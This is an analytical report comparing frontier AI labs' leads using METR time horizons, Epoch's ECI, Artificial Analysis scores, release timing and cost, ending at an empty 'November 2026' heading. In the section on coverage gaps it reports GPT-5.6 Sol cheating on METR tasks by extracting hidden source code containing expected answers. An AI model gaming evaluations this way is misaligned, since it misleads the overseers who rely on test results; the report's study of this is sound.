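In METR's version 1.1 data, as corrected in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. GPT-5.2's horizons are about 5.9 hours and 66 minutes. METR estimates that the longest 50% horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, so Anthropic's lead at 50% is

131 × log2(12.0 / 5.9) = 134 days,

or almost four and a half months. At 80%, it is

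131 × log2(70 / 66) = 11 days.

The doubling time of 131 days describes the 50% horizon, but METR says that the 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend.

The leads differ because the two models' curves have different slopes. The horizons imply a slope of about 0.60 for Opus 4.6 and 0.83 for GPT-5.2, which gives these predicted success rates:

| Length of task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
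| 4 minutes | 96% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 58% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 31% |

Opus 4.6 does better on long tasks, GPT-5.2 does slightly better on short ones, and the curves cross at just under an hour. For any success rate p and doubling time D, model A's lead over model B is

D × [log2(hA / hB) − (1/bA − 1/bB) × log2(p / (1 − p))].

The second term is zero at 50% and grows as the required success rate rises. At 90%, Opus 4.6's horizon is 18 minutes and GPT-5.2's is 25, which would put OpenAI two months ahead.

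The difference in slopes may be mostly noise, so it does not establish that Anthropic had the more capable model and OpenAI the more reliable one. In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR found that giving every model the same slope predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than giving each model its own. With a shared slope, the second term disappears and the lead is the same at every success rate.

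METR's results imply that Opus 4.6's horizons would then be about 8.4 hours at a 50% success rate and 96 minutes at 80%, with a slope of about 0.84. GPT-5.2's slope is already very close to that, so its horizons should hardly change. Anthropic's lead would be a little over two months at either success rate. This is probably a better single estimate than 134 days or 11 days.

All of these figures are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or almost 16 months of progress, and its lower end is below GPT-5.2's central estimate. As with the ECI, the difference between two models may be more certain than either result, because both models attempted the same tasks. But METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, so its published intervals do not show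 how certain the difference is.

Opus 4.6 came out 56 days after GPT-5.2, so at the usual pace of progress it should be about 56 days ahead. Its lead was 78 days longer than that on the 50% time horizon but 45 days shorter on the 80% time horizon.

### What happens without the public tasks

Of METR's 228 tasks, 34 are public, so models could have seen them in training. When METR excluded these tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%.

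If GPT-5.2's horizon stayed at 5.9 hours, Anthropic's lead without the public tasks would be 37 days instead of 134. The lead would be 19 days if GPT-5.2's horizon rose by 10% and 57 days if it fell by 10%. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon drops to about 51 minutes, which is less than GPT-5.2's 66 minutes on the full suite. This doesn't show that OpenAI was ahead at 80%, because most recent models' 80% horizons also fell when the public tasks were removed.

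Almost all of Opus 4.6's drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five long machine learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of attempts, compared with 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of work in general. METR therefore considers the high scores genuine.

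Contamination probably doesn't explain Anthropic's lead, but that lead still depends on very few tasks. A suite with five more or five fewer optimisation tasks would have been just as reasonable and could have changed the lead by months.

### How version 1.1 changed the lead

The previous version of the suite, 1.0, had 170 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised another 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

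METR then retested 14 models. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%. The table shows how the margin between them changed, using each version's doubling time since 2023.

| Version | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Doubling time | Opus 4.5 ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 289 minutes | 138 minutes | 165 days | 176 days |
| 1.1 | 320 minutes | 214 minutes | 131 days | 76 days |

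The new version cut Opus 4.5's margin by 100 days. About 64 of those days come from the change in the two horizons, and the rest come from the shorter doubling time. GPT-5's new result was well within its old interval of 68 to 281 minutes, so the two versions are consistent.

The doubling time fell because older models' horizons went down while newer models' went up. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rules for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old results for the earliest models.

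METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while the horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. At the old doubling time, Sonnet 4.5's margin over o3 was 62 days in Vivaria and 177 in Inspect. Much of the difference between those margins was probably due to chance. METR did find that o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria on the old tasks, but on the new suite its horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

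### Curve shape, noisy times and a mistake in the fit

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly penalized steep slopes when fitting curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A very strong model succeeds on most of the tasks, so a curve that is too shallow reaches 50% only at a longer task length. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The error also affected estimates of leads, because it did not inflate all horizons equally. akimakimov's *AGI Progress Journal* lists 870 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 394 for GPT-5.2, which appear to be figures from before the correction. They imply a lead of 150 days, compared with 134 days after the correction.

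METR then examined how much other reasonable choices would matter:

| Source of uncertainty | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | Not stated separately |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models (0 to 60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0 to 50%) |
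| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower for recent models | Smaller effect |

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but even strong models occasionally fail them. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had only improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

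METR tried 11 alternative methods, including curves that allow for occasional careless errors and methods that assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% time horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. If differences this large affected one model and not its rival, they would change the estimated lead by about 77 and 131 days, respectively.

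The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of 4. The tasks that appear longest are likely to include many whose length METR has overestimated, for the same reason that the best of several noisy arena ratings is usually too high. This especially inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

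One way to estimate how noise in the human times affects the horizons is to add more noise, measure the change, and extrapolate back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on the exact figure, because adding noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

The shortage of very long tasks makes all these problems worse. No task in version 1.1 is longer than 30 hours, and METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to locate the point where its curve reaches 50%. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. After that, the suite could show that two models were both very good, but not which lab was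 ahead or by how much.

### Is each doubling worth the same?

Converting horizons into months assumes that every doubling represents a similar amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this with METR's results for 26 models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f, which the data could bend:

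ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log2 t).

Each model has its own ability a, while b and f are the same for all models. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty and accounts for similarities within task families and between repeated attempts. Those similarities are large. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result, but METR's assumptions predict only about 60%. Repeating an attempt therefore adds less information than it seems to.

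The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is only slightly harder for an AI than one that takes two. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. At METR's doubling time, each would equal 435 days of progress.

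On all 12 scores the statisticians compared, both of their versions predicted results on unseen task families better than a METR-style curve with a shared slope. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, which were mainly from the time of GPT-4. If one lab's model had a horizon of four minutes and another's had 15, the usual formula would give a lead of more than eight months, even though the two models might be close in ability. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same, so this problem has little effect when comparing Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2.

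Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the abilities in their second version. After rescaling, the two agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Their own improved horizons agreed less well with those abilities. They suggest that METR's straight-line method may measure general ability on the suite more accurately than it measures horizons. That is somewhat reassuring for estimates of a lead, which should reflect the difference in ability rather than how quickly a model's horizon crosses the flat part of the curve.

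*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how uncertainty in the human task times affects the time horizons and their trend. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when all the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other.

An error shared by all tasks has little effect on the estimated lead. If every task really takes twice as long as METR believes, both labs' horizons double and their ratio stays the same. Errors that affect some models more than others can change the lead. For example, METR ignores failed human attempts when it sets a task's length, and ErnestScribbler found that including them raises horizons by 28 to 47%, depending on the model. If the leading model were at one end of that range and its rival at the other, the estimated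 lead would change by 26 days.

METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test for. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. Horizons would then have grown faster than METR's chart shows, and a given ratio would correspond to a shorter lead.

### The November 2026 update

METR replaced its ageing task suite with TH2 on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes TH2 and introduces a capability index called MCI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

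The best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information). METR found much weaker results on a few additional tasks that require judgment.

Progress has been faster than at least one METR researcher expected. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra reached that level when it was released on 2 September, four months early. Version 1.1 and TH2 contain different tasks, but their results are reasonably consistent. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in early February, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would bring that to 40 hours by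 mid-August.

The new doubling time is about 110 days. The next table applies this and METR's earlier estimates to the version 1.1 horizons of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

| Trend | Doubling time | Lead at 50% | Lead at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, versions 1.0 and 1.1 combined | 196 days | 201 days | 17 days |
| Since 2023, version 1.0 | 165 days | 169 days | 14 days |
| Since 2023, version 1.1 | 131 days | 134 days | 11 days |
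| November 2026 update | 110 days | 112 days | 9 days |
| Since 2024, version 1.1 | 89 days | 91 days | 8 days |

The estimated lead changes by a factor of about 2 depending on the choice of trend, and by a factor of 12 depending on whether time horizons are measured at a 50% or 80% success rate.

A horizon of "about a working week" is too imprecise to establish which lab leads now. It could mean 30 hours or 50, and at the new pace, growing from one to the other takes more than two and a half months. Many of the human task times used to calculate horizons are also less certain than before, because most of those in the new suite are estimates.

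Estimated times could also distort the scale. Nguyen and Fithian had warned in October that the nearly straight relationship between human time and difficulty might not continue beyond 30 hours. If tasks of 40 and 80 hours are almost equally hard for an AI, a model could double its horizon with little real improvement, as happened between two and 30 minutes. They recommend publishing the curve that relates time to difficulty alongside any new horizons, so readers can see where it flattens. Where the curve is flat, an ability score is a better basis for estimating a lead than the horizon.

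### Are the tasks realistic?

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic scorer, which most jobs lack. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this makes AI look far more capable than it is in practice. Naam compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the real-world horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, by Faisal's account. The benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam took these from estimates that others had derived from ECI scores, not from METR's own measurements.

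According to Faisal, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks set by its employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

The size of Naam's gap also depends on how many of the employees' requests were possible, an objection Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of the requests are impossible, perhaps because the model lacks access to a file. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the model must succeed on 94% of the others. On Opus 4.6's curve, that requirement alone would cut the time horizon from 70 minutes to seven. A small share of impossible tasks can therefore produce a large gap at 80%, though a person trying to delegate work would experience those failures too.

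METR accepts much of the criticism. It describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work, and found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. The agents also did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. METR's two-hour tasks are ones that would take a new employee or a freelancer about two hours, and someone who already knew the project would need less time. METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and goals that a program cannot score.

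METR defends the trend on the grounds that horizons have also grown exponentially in other fields, although their lengths differ greatly. The method works less well in some fields than in others. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the time people needed for a video-understanding task was a poor guide to whether an AI could do it. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of paid work. In such fields, a longer horizon might be only weak evidence of greater capability.

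Unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem for forecasts of what AI will do than for comparisons between labs. If messy work shortened every model's horizon by a factor of 33, the ratios between horizons would stay the same, and so would the leads. But the factor may differ between labs. A lab that trains heavily on checkable programming tasks could gain more on METR's suite than in ordinary use. In Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, Claude models were unusually strong at agentic work relative to their general capability, so Anthropic's lead on METR's tasks may overstate its lead in other kinds of work.

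## Which models and dates are counted

An estimated lead can change by months even when the test and the scores stay the same. It also depends on the date from which the analyst counts a model, whether the model must be publicly available, how much computation it may use, and how the analyst treats models that nobody has tested.

### Announcement and release dates

OpenAI showed its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Epoch AI lists both dates in its July 2026 table, where o3 scores 147.10 on the ECI. The choice of date changes how long OpenAI's rivals took to catch up:

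| Rival model | ECI score | Wait since o3's announcement | Wait since o3's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (5 June 2025) | 146.17 | 167 days | 50 days |
| xAI's Grok 4 (9 July 2025) | 147.10 | 201 days | 84 days |

With the usual 1-point tolerance, Gemini 2.5 Pro counts as a match, so OpenAI's lead over Google was either seven weeks or five and a half months.

The choice of date can also change which lab counts as ahead. On 25 March 2025, Google released an earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.92. OpenAI's best released model at the time, o1, scored 142.74, so Google led by 2.18 points, or 1.7 months at 15 points a year. If o3 counts from its announcement, OpenAI led by 2.18 points that day instead. OpenAI's runs of 194 and 216 days in first place, and Google's 22 days between them, then become a single OpenAI run of 432 days.

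One weakness of announcement dates is that the scores usually belong to a later version. The o3 in Epoch AI's table is the April version, and the one OpenAI showed in December may have been better or worse. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o has a publication date of 13 May 2024, when OpenAI introduced the original GPT-4o. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, but the version in the table is from May. Sorting by announcement date would end GPT-4's long run in first place two weeks early because of a version that Google had not yet released.

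A model can also have more than one release date. OpenAI released o1 to ChatGPT subscribers on 5 December 2024 and to developers on 17 December. Epoch AI counts from the later date, so o1 is in first place for 98 days instead of 110.

The announcement date is the better starting point for estimating when a lab had a capability, or when its rivals learned it was possible. The release date is better for studying misuse and copying, since rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't use.

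### Who led in June 2026?

In the spring and summer of 2026, the strongest models were often available to only a few organisations, or to nobody outside the lab.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | METR tests an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview |
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, which selected partners are already using |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro |
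| 28 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its partners |
| 12 June | A US export-control order leads Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | OpenAI gives a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The US government lifts its restrictions on Anthropic's models |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins to restore access |
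| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The partners belonged to Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme in which organisations used Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs. Fable 5 was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 was only for Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said the government seemed to be worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Willison's script, which called Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access less than five hours after Anthropic received the order. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported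 that the restrictions ended 18 days later.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 changed the lead among public models, but which lab led depends on which of the two main indices is used. Artificial Analysis scored Opus 4.8 at 56 on version 4.1 of its index, so Anthropic still led OpenAI, but by 1 point instead of 5. On the ECI's July scores, OpenAI already led by a week, and the withdrawal increased its lead to 2.4 months, the same as before Fable 5 came out.

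Fable 5 scores higher than GPT-5.5 Pro in Epoch AI's September data, so which model led during Fable 5's withdrawal depends on whether withdrawn models count. If they do, Fable 5 had led continuously for 84 days by 1 September. If only models open to the public count, Fable 5 led for three days in June, GPT-5.5 Pro led for the next 19, and Fable 5 then led for the 62 days to 1 September.

OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, was not public during those weeks either. OpenAI first released it in a limited preview at the government's request, then publicly 13 days later. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, attributes the delay to the government's cybersecurity concerns. From 26 June to 1 July, people outside the preview could use neither GPT-5.6 nor Fable 5.

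Counting only public models makes sense for estimating the risk of public misuse, because people can't use a model for new attacks once the lab has switched it off. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours, but a lab can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Public availability is a poor guide to what a lab can do internally. The order limited which employees could use Fable 5 but didn't make the model less capable.

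### How far internal models run ahead

Outsiders rarely learn when a lab finished a model, but they sometimes see signs of it before the public release. These dates give minimum estimates of how long labs have had models that the public did not:

| Model | First sign outside the lab | Public release | Delay | Equivalent at 15 ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI's announcement | 16 April 2025 | 117 days | 4.8 points |
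| Mythos Preview | METR's test in March 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 70 to 100 days | 2.9 to 4.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 | Partner preview | 9 July 2026 | 13 days | 0.5 points |

Fable 5 is a different model from Mythos Preview, but Artificial Analysis described it as the first public model of the Mythos class. The real delays must be longer, since each lab had its model before anyone outside saw it. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, and mentions incidents that OpenAI had found while monitoring its staff's use of AI. METR also received a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards. If the safeguards block some tasks, a lab can have a more capable version of a model than the public does, even after release.

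A delay at one lab does not necessarily mean that the lab is further ahead than it seems, because its rivals delay releases too. If lab A keeps its model for dA days before release and lab B keeps its model for dB days,

internal lead = public lead + dA − dB.

Google released a matching model 50 days after OpenAI released o3. The 167-day lead in the first table assumes that Google released its model on the day it was ready. If Google had instead held the model for 60 days before releasing it, OpenAI's internal lead would be 50 + 117 − 60 = 107 days.

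The same problem makes it hard to say who was ahead in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro came out 47 days before Fable 5, but Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview at least three weeks before GPT-5.5 Pro's release. If that early version was already as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic may have been first. However, Epoch AI lists the early version without a score. Epoch's table also includes a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 Pro, so OpenAI also had a version of its model before the release date.

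Government reviews could make these delays more common. An executive order from June 2026 calls for a framework in which companies may give the government access to new models up to 30 days before a broader release, according to Fortune (2026). If one lab waits the full 30 days and its rival does not, the public lead shifts by a month, or about 1.2 ECI points, even though neither lab's research has changed.

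Unreleased models matter most for what labs can do themselves, including research on their next models. Newsroom America reports that METR claimed, in a heavily redacted study published in November 2026, that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. The most recent public comparisons mostly leave out unreleased models. Kinniment and colleagues present METR's November results as evaluations of public models. The two models at the top of the ECI that month had also been released, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

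### Effort and cost

GPT-5.5 Pro uses more computation per answer than GPT-5.5. OpenAI released both on the same day, but GPT-5.5 Pro scores 2.66 ECI points higher in the July table, or about two months of progress. The leader can therefore depend on which of the two is counted. On the day of its release, Fable 5 was a week behind GPT-5.5 Pro and 1.9 months ahead of GPT-5.5.

The difference between OpenAI's standard and Pro models has grown:

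| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Gap | Gap at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.48 | 0.48 | 12 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.75 | 154.72 | 0.97 | 24 days |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.22 | 157.91 | 1.69 | 41 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.63 | 161.29 | 2.66 | 65 days |

Some of this growth may be noise. If it is real, the decision to include Pro models matters more than it did in 2025.

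Epoch AI gives Pro models their own ECI scores but combines the effort settings of each model. GPT-5.5 scores 158.63 at both low and extra-high effort, so the ECI doesn't measure how much of a lead comes from extra effort. Artificial Analysis scores the settings separately. In version 4.1.1 of its index, Fable 5.1's scores differed by up to 8 points across settings, more than the model's 5-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

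One way to make the comparison fairer is to give each model the same budget. The tester runs each model at several effort settings and records the score and the average cost per task. This produces a curve for each model, and the lead at a given budget is the vertical distance between the curves. Artificial Analysis calculates the average cost by dividing the total cost of running its index by the number of tasks. Its June 2026 figures for four models show how the best choice depends on the budget:

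| Budget per task | Best of the four models | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| $0.04 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 |
| $0.99 | GPT-5.5 | 55 |
| $1.78 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 |
| $3.25 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |

These figures cover only one effort setting per model, so they don't establish that OpenAI led at 99 cents per task. Suppose Opus 4.8 scored 52 at a lower setting that cost 60 cents per task. A straight line between its two results, with cost on a logarithmic scale, would give it 53.8 points at 99 cents. OpenAI would then lead by 1.2 points at that budget, while Anthropic leads by 5 points when cost is ignored.

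One attempt by Fable 5 cost as much as three by GPT-5.5, so a user could also spend the money on more attempts by GPT-5.5. Extra attempts are most useful in work such as programming, where a test can often show which answer is right.

Scores at maximum effort are the best guide to what a lab or a well-funded attacker could achieve on a few important tasks, while scores at equal cost are more relevant to everyday work and to misuse that requires thousands of attempts. But equal-cost comparisons use public prices, which a lab doesn't pay to run its own model. Those prices also reflect the company's profit margin and discounts, so a lead at equal cost is partly the result of business decisions.

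### Gaps in coverage

In August 2026, METR's page still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, which had all come out in April. METR tells readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation requires about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR has limited staff time and prioritizes tests that inform risk assessments.

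These gaps once made the wrong lab appear to lead. When METR added Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, the model's horizon was 289 minutes, and the best OpenAI model on the page had 162. Anthropic seemed to be four and a half months ahead, based on the 165-day doubling time of METR's task suite at that point. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 eight days earlier, and METR did not add it until 4 February 2026, 47 days after adding Opus 4.5. In the version 1.1 results from before the March correction, GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 394 minutes and Opus 4.5 had 320, which put OpenAI 39 days ahead.

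The wait for a result also varies between labs. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page 15 days after release, GPT-5.4 after 36 days, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro after 55 and 77 days. A reader checking the page on a random day in early 2026 would have been more likely to see an outdated result for Google than for Anthropic.

A model may lack a usable score even after METR has tested it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts. The last column uses the 131-day doubling time to compare each result with Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours.

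| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon | 95% interval | Compared with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 11 days behind |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 11 months ahead |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated | More than 19 months ahead |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. The largest estimate is therefore very unlikely to reflect a real lead.

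Guessing an untested model's time horizon from its score on another measure is also risky. Google's June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is within a point of o3 on the ECI, but when METR eventually tested it, its time horizon was only 39 minutes, compared with about 90 for o3, as the forum user tdko noted. That is a difference of 1.2 doublings, or more than six months at the doubling time of 165 days. A lead on METR's measure is therefore most reliable for dates when METR had results for both labs' best models.

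## The same labs on different measures

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in mid-2025

The next table adds models from xAI and Anthropic to the comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, using the scores in Epoch AI's July 2026 table and METR's original results. The last column gives the horizon each model would have if the ECI predicted it perfectly. The calculation starts from o3's METR result and counts every 5 ECI points as one doubling of the horizon, a rule of thumb from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

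| Model | ECI score | 50% time horizon | Horizon implied by the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 147.10 | 92 minutes | 92 minutes |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 147.10 | 110 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146.17 | 39 minutes | 81 minutes |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 143.10 | 80 minutes | 53 minutes |

OpenAI led Google by about three weeks on the ECI but by more than six months on time horizons. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was two and a half months ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4 on the ECI but more than five and a half months behind it on time horizons.

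This is probably because METR's tasks are mostly programming, which was not Gemini 2.5 Pro's strength. It did better than o3 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but worse on the programming test SWE-bench Verified. Its score of about 60% on that test suggested a horizon of around 50 minutes, much closer to the measured 39 minutes than the 81 suggested by the ECI. METR's horizons are often uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction, so some of the gap may be noise.

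### Winter 2025–26

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The table compares the three labs on four measures. The METR row covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, with results from before the March 2026 correction.

| Measure | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Anthropic's distance from first place |
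|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, July 2026 data | 153.75 | 153.43 | 149.62 | 3.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.0 | 51 | 48 | 49 | 2 points |
| METR 50% horizon, version 1.1 | 394 minutes | – | 320 minutes | 39 days |
| Text arena, 5 December | At most 1,481 | 1,491 | At most 1,481 | At least 10 points |

Anthropic trailed on all four measures that winter, but how far is less clear. Its 4.13-point gap to OpenAI on the ECI equals 2.8 months if the frontier rises 18 points a year, or 3.8 months if it rises 13. The trend reading rises to 4.1 months if GPT-5.2 Pro counts as OpenAI's best model. The waiting reading gives a similar answer of about 3.6 months, because Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5 and came within a point of its score. The 39-day lag on METR's measure could easily be zero, since the ratio of 1.23 between the two labs' horizons is small compared with the uncertainty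 in either one.

Second place depends on the index. Google was three months ahead of Anthropic on the ECI but one point behind it on the Artificial Analysis index. Because Artificial Analysis rounds its scores, the actual gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 2 points. Still, the difference between the indexes fits the "Claudiness" that Epoch AI found in Claude models of 2025.

In the text arena, before OpenAI released GPT-5.2, Google was first and xAI was second with 1,481 points. At the arena's pace of 3 points a month, a 10-point gap equals a little over three months, but each rating has a margin of ±7 points, so the gap could be anywhere from almost zero to six and a half months. Gaps on the Artificial Analysis index are harder to convert to months because the company replaced version 4.0 after about five months, a short period for measuring a rate of progress.

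### June 2026

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, led OpenAI by nearly 5 points on the Artificial Analysis index but almost tied with OpenAI on the ECI. The results differ partly because the two comparisons are with different OpenAI models.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5 | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, July 2026 data | 161.00 | 161.29 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | One week behind |
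| ECI, July 2026 data | 161.00 | 158.63 (GPT-5.5) | 1.9 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | 60 | 55 (GPT-5.5) | 5 points, or roughly 2.7 months |
| GDPval-AA, version 2 | 1,818 | 1,531 (GPT-5.5) | 287 Elo points |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 88% | 75% (GPT-5.5) | 13 percentage points |

The estimate of 2.7 months uses two Claude models to convert between the indices. Fable 5 scored 4 points more than Claude Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index and 2.73 points more on the ECI. At that ratio, 5 Artificial Analysis points equal 3.4 ECI points, or 2.7 months. Rounding alone could put the true figure between about 2 and 3.5 months. Comparing Fable 5 with the standard GPT-5.5 on both indices therefore gives estimates of the lead that differ by about a month, and perhaps by much less.

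How long OpenAI took to catch up with Fable 5 depends on the version of the Artificial Analysis index. On version 4.1.1, GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Fable 5 on 9 July, after 30 days. On version 4.3, GPT-5.6 Sol was still 3 points behind, and OpenAI didn't catch up until GPT-6 Astra on 2 September, after 85 days.

Anthropic also led OpenAI on tests of agents. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier* reports that Fable 5 came first in Agent Arena, which evaluates models on long tasks set by real users. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 overall and on how well it took direction, even though GPT-5.5 ran at a higher effort setting. METR's page had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, so it could not be used to check this lead.

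Google's position varied even more. Its best model on the ECI, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 6.2 points, or five months, behind GPT-5.5 Pro. But on Mercor's APEX-Agents test, Google clearly beat OpenAI and may have been ahead of Anthropic too.

### November 2026

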